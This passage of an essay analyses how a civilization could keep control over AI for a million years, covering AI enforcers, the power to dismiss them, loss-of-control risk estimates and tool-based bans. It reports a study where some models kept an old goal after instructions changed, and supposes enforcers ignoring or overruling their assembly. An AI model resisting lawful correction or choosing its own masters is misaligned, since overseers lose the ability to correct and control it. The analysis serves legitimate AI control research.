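A government that doesn't decay could be worse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he worries most about a competent world government with bad values. The better Finnveden and colleagues' methods work, the longer such a government could last.

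Aliens are less of a threat over a million years. Hanson expects a civilization from Earth to face competition from them in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could overthrow even a dominant institution, but think a first encounter is probably billions of years away.

### The enforcers are agents

An AI enforcer has to discover a forbidden agent, decide what to do and act before the agent spreads, without waiting for an assembly to approve each step, so the enforcer is an agent too. If a civilization installs such enforcers to protect tool AI, it immediately stops relying on tool AI alone and puts agents in charge of the police and the army.

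The comet-watchers couldn't avoid this by having officers approve every raid. The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe avoids problems of succession and mutiny because it doesn't need biological staff. Officers who have to approve each raid can die, refuse or join the other side, so requiring their approval would bring back the old causes of instability.

The institution could outlast the beings it was meant to protect, and might keep enforcing a ban on agents for millions of years after the last member of the assembly had died. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could survive a volcanic winter on nuclear power and wouldn't catch diseases. Animals that depend on plants and sunlight are more fragile.

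This means that the best method anyone has proposed for enforcing a rule for a million years can't enforce a ban on agents without making an enormous exception to the ban. That doesn't refute *AGI and Lock-in*, which doesn't try to show that AI can remain a tool.

### Who can dismiss them?

The comet-watchers would have given up tool AI, but they would still be in control if they could change the enforcers' orders or dismiss them. If the enforcers instead followed the founders' constitution forever, whatever later generations wanted, biological beings would have lost control when the enforcers took office, even if every citizen approved of the constitution and nobody ever rebelled.

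Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. They think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as votes and moral reflection. This design would preserve biological control but also bring back some of the risk the enforcers were supposed to remove.

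Let d be the chance per century that the enforcers turn against the civilization, and f the chance that an attempt to dismiss them then fails. Let m be the chance per century that voters or a faction use the power to change the rules to give control away permanently. The risk of losing control is then about

m + df

If d is 1 in 10,000 and f is 10 percent, bad enforcers add only 1 in 100,000 to the risk of losing control each century. For an even chance of keeping control for a million years, m then has to be below about 6 in 100,000. If m is 1 in 1,000, the control half-life is about 69,000 years, and perfect enforcers would barely lengthen it. The civilization could reduce m to zero by abolishing the power to change the rules, but it would lose control by doing so.

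It could instead make permanent decisions slow. Suppose the assembly has a 1 percent chance per century of wanting to hand over control for good, and a handover needs approval in three successive centuries. If each century's assembly decides independently, the risk falls to about one in a million per century. But opinions tend to persist. If each approval has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another in the next century, the risk is about 1 in 400 per century, and the half-life of biological control is only about 28,000 years.

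Dismissing the enforcers isn't itself a loss of control. Suppose the risk of losing control is one in a million per century with enforcers and 1 percent without them. A civilization that went without them for one century in every thousand would still have about a 90 percent chance of keeping control for a million years. If it went without them for one century in ten, its chance would be about 1 in 22,000. The civilization could therefore dismiss its enforcers occasionally and still probably keep control, and doing so would also show that its power to dismiss them still worked.

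The enforcers might not obey a lawful change to their orders. Menon and colleagues gave AI models one goal for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to the opposite goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct. An enforcer designed to ignore bad arguments for a million years might treat the assembly's new orders as another bad argument.

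An enforcement institution might also obey the wrong people. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which an agent loses its goal, from "binding drift", in which the agent keeps the goal but loses track of what it refers to. Over a million years, the comet-watchers might split into several species, each with an assembly that claims to be the original one. Somebody would have to decide which assembly could give the enforcers orders, and because the enforcers command the police, they would probably make that decision themselves.

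Even an assembly that everyone recognised might not use its power well. Tomasik doubts that a person could understand a galaxy-wide network of very fast machines well enough to form sensible opinions about what it should do. The assembly would also depend on the enforcers for most of its information about them.

A constitution could let the assembly change everything except its own power to make changes, so that the enforcers would block only a permanent handover of control. But it would often be unclear whether a decision amounted to one, for example if the assembly voted to have machines draft all future laws. If the enforcers could veto that vote as a disguised handover, they could overrule the assembly on the most important question it faces. If the assembly could override the veto, it could hand over control by declaring that the vote was not a handover.

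### Enforcing a ban with tools

A civilization could also try to enforce its rules without agents. The table shows how five ways of doing so would probably affect each source of risk.

| Policy | Accidents | Pressure to build agents | Changes in the controllers | Factions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitors, biological police | About the same | Higher | About the same | Lower | Surveillance |
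| Physical limits on hardware | Lower | Lower | About the same | Lower | Fewer useful tools |
| Permanent ceiling on capability | Lower | Somewhat lower | Lower | Higher | Lost discoveries |
| Deliberate stagnation | Lower | Higher in emergencies | Slower drift in values | Higher | Lost growth, weaker defences |
| Very long-lived officials | About the same | About the same | Lower | Higher | Bad leaders who stay |

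Monitoring seems the most natural job for a tool. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI that isn't an agent to be useful for stability, because its limited scope could make it more predictable. A system like Bengio's Scientist AI could estimate how likely a workshop is to be building an agent, and police could decide whether to search it. But most alarms would be false. Suppose the monitor checks a billion workshops a year and wrongly flags one in a million. The police would make 1,000 needless searches a year, or 100,000 for each real agent if one appeared every century. They would probably become careless, or ask to let the monitor shut down suspicious machines by itself. The police would also be an armed group whose members could rebel.

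Physical limits don't need anyone to judge each case. A fuse that melts when a computer draws too much power enforces a limit without having any goals. But low limits on computing power are hard to police. If *AGI and Lock-in* is right that eight of the leading chips of 2022 could match a brain's computing power, the hardware for a forbidden agent might fit in a cupboard. Inspectors would do better to watch chip factories. If chips wore out after 20 years and every factory was under guard, a hidden stock would become useless within a few decades. This works only while chip factories are large and rare. Neither fuses nor factory guards would stop a tool that stays within its limits from giving bad advice, or a civilization from deciding to remove the fuses.

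A permanent ban on AI above a certain level of capability would keep AI simple enough for biological experts to check. It would also make accidents less likely and give people more reason to keep their skills. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a dominant institution might need a similar ban, because its enforcers couldn't reliably watch an AI much more capable than they were. But a ban would give a faction more to gain by cheating, since one better machine could put it ahead of everyone else.

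The ceiling would also have to be low. Human-level AI is enough to build the kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues describe, so if the comet-watchers allowed machines at that level, a faction could use them to staff its own permanent government. A lower ceiling would make them much safer, but they would lose the very powerful tools they wanted to keep and might have no machine capable of planning how to deflect the comet.

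Stagnation goes further and stops all technological progress. It would end step risk, though not state risk, and probably slow changes in values. But a faction that secretly resumed research would gain an even larger advantage than under a ceiling. A civilization that stopped too early could also be helpless in a natural disaster, when it would be most tempted to let its machines act. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk never changed, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, even without any risk from AI. Stagnation is therefore much more attractive after a civilization has learned to stop comets and settled more than one planet.

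Very long-lived officials would reduce the number of handovers. In rich countries, a ten-year-old has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a year. Officials whose risk stayed that low would live about 10,000 years on average, so a post held for life would change hands about 100 times in a million years. But most rulers lose power for other reasons. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's finding that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in office only four years longer. A small group that ruled for thousands of years could also become a faction itself, with more experience and better connections than anyone who tried to remove it.

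MacAskill suggests that biological people might eventually be able to alter their own brains to make their beliefs and preferences permanent. Long-lived officials could then make themselves permanently unwilling to lift the ban on AI agents. But they would be as inflexible as AI enforcers following a fixed constitution, and biological beings would keep control only if someone else could replace these officials.
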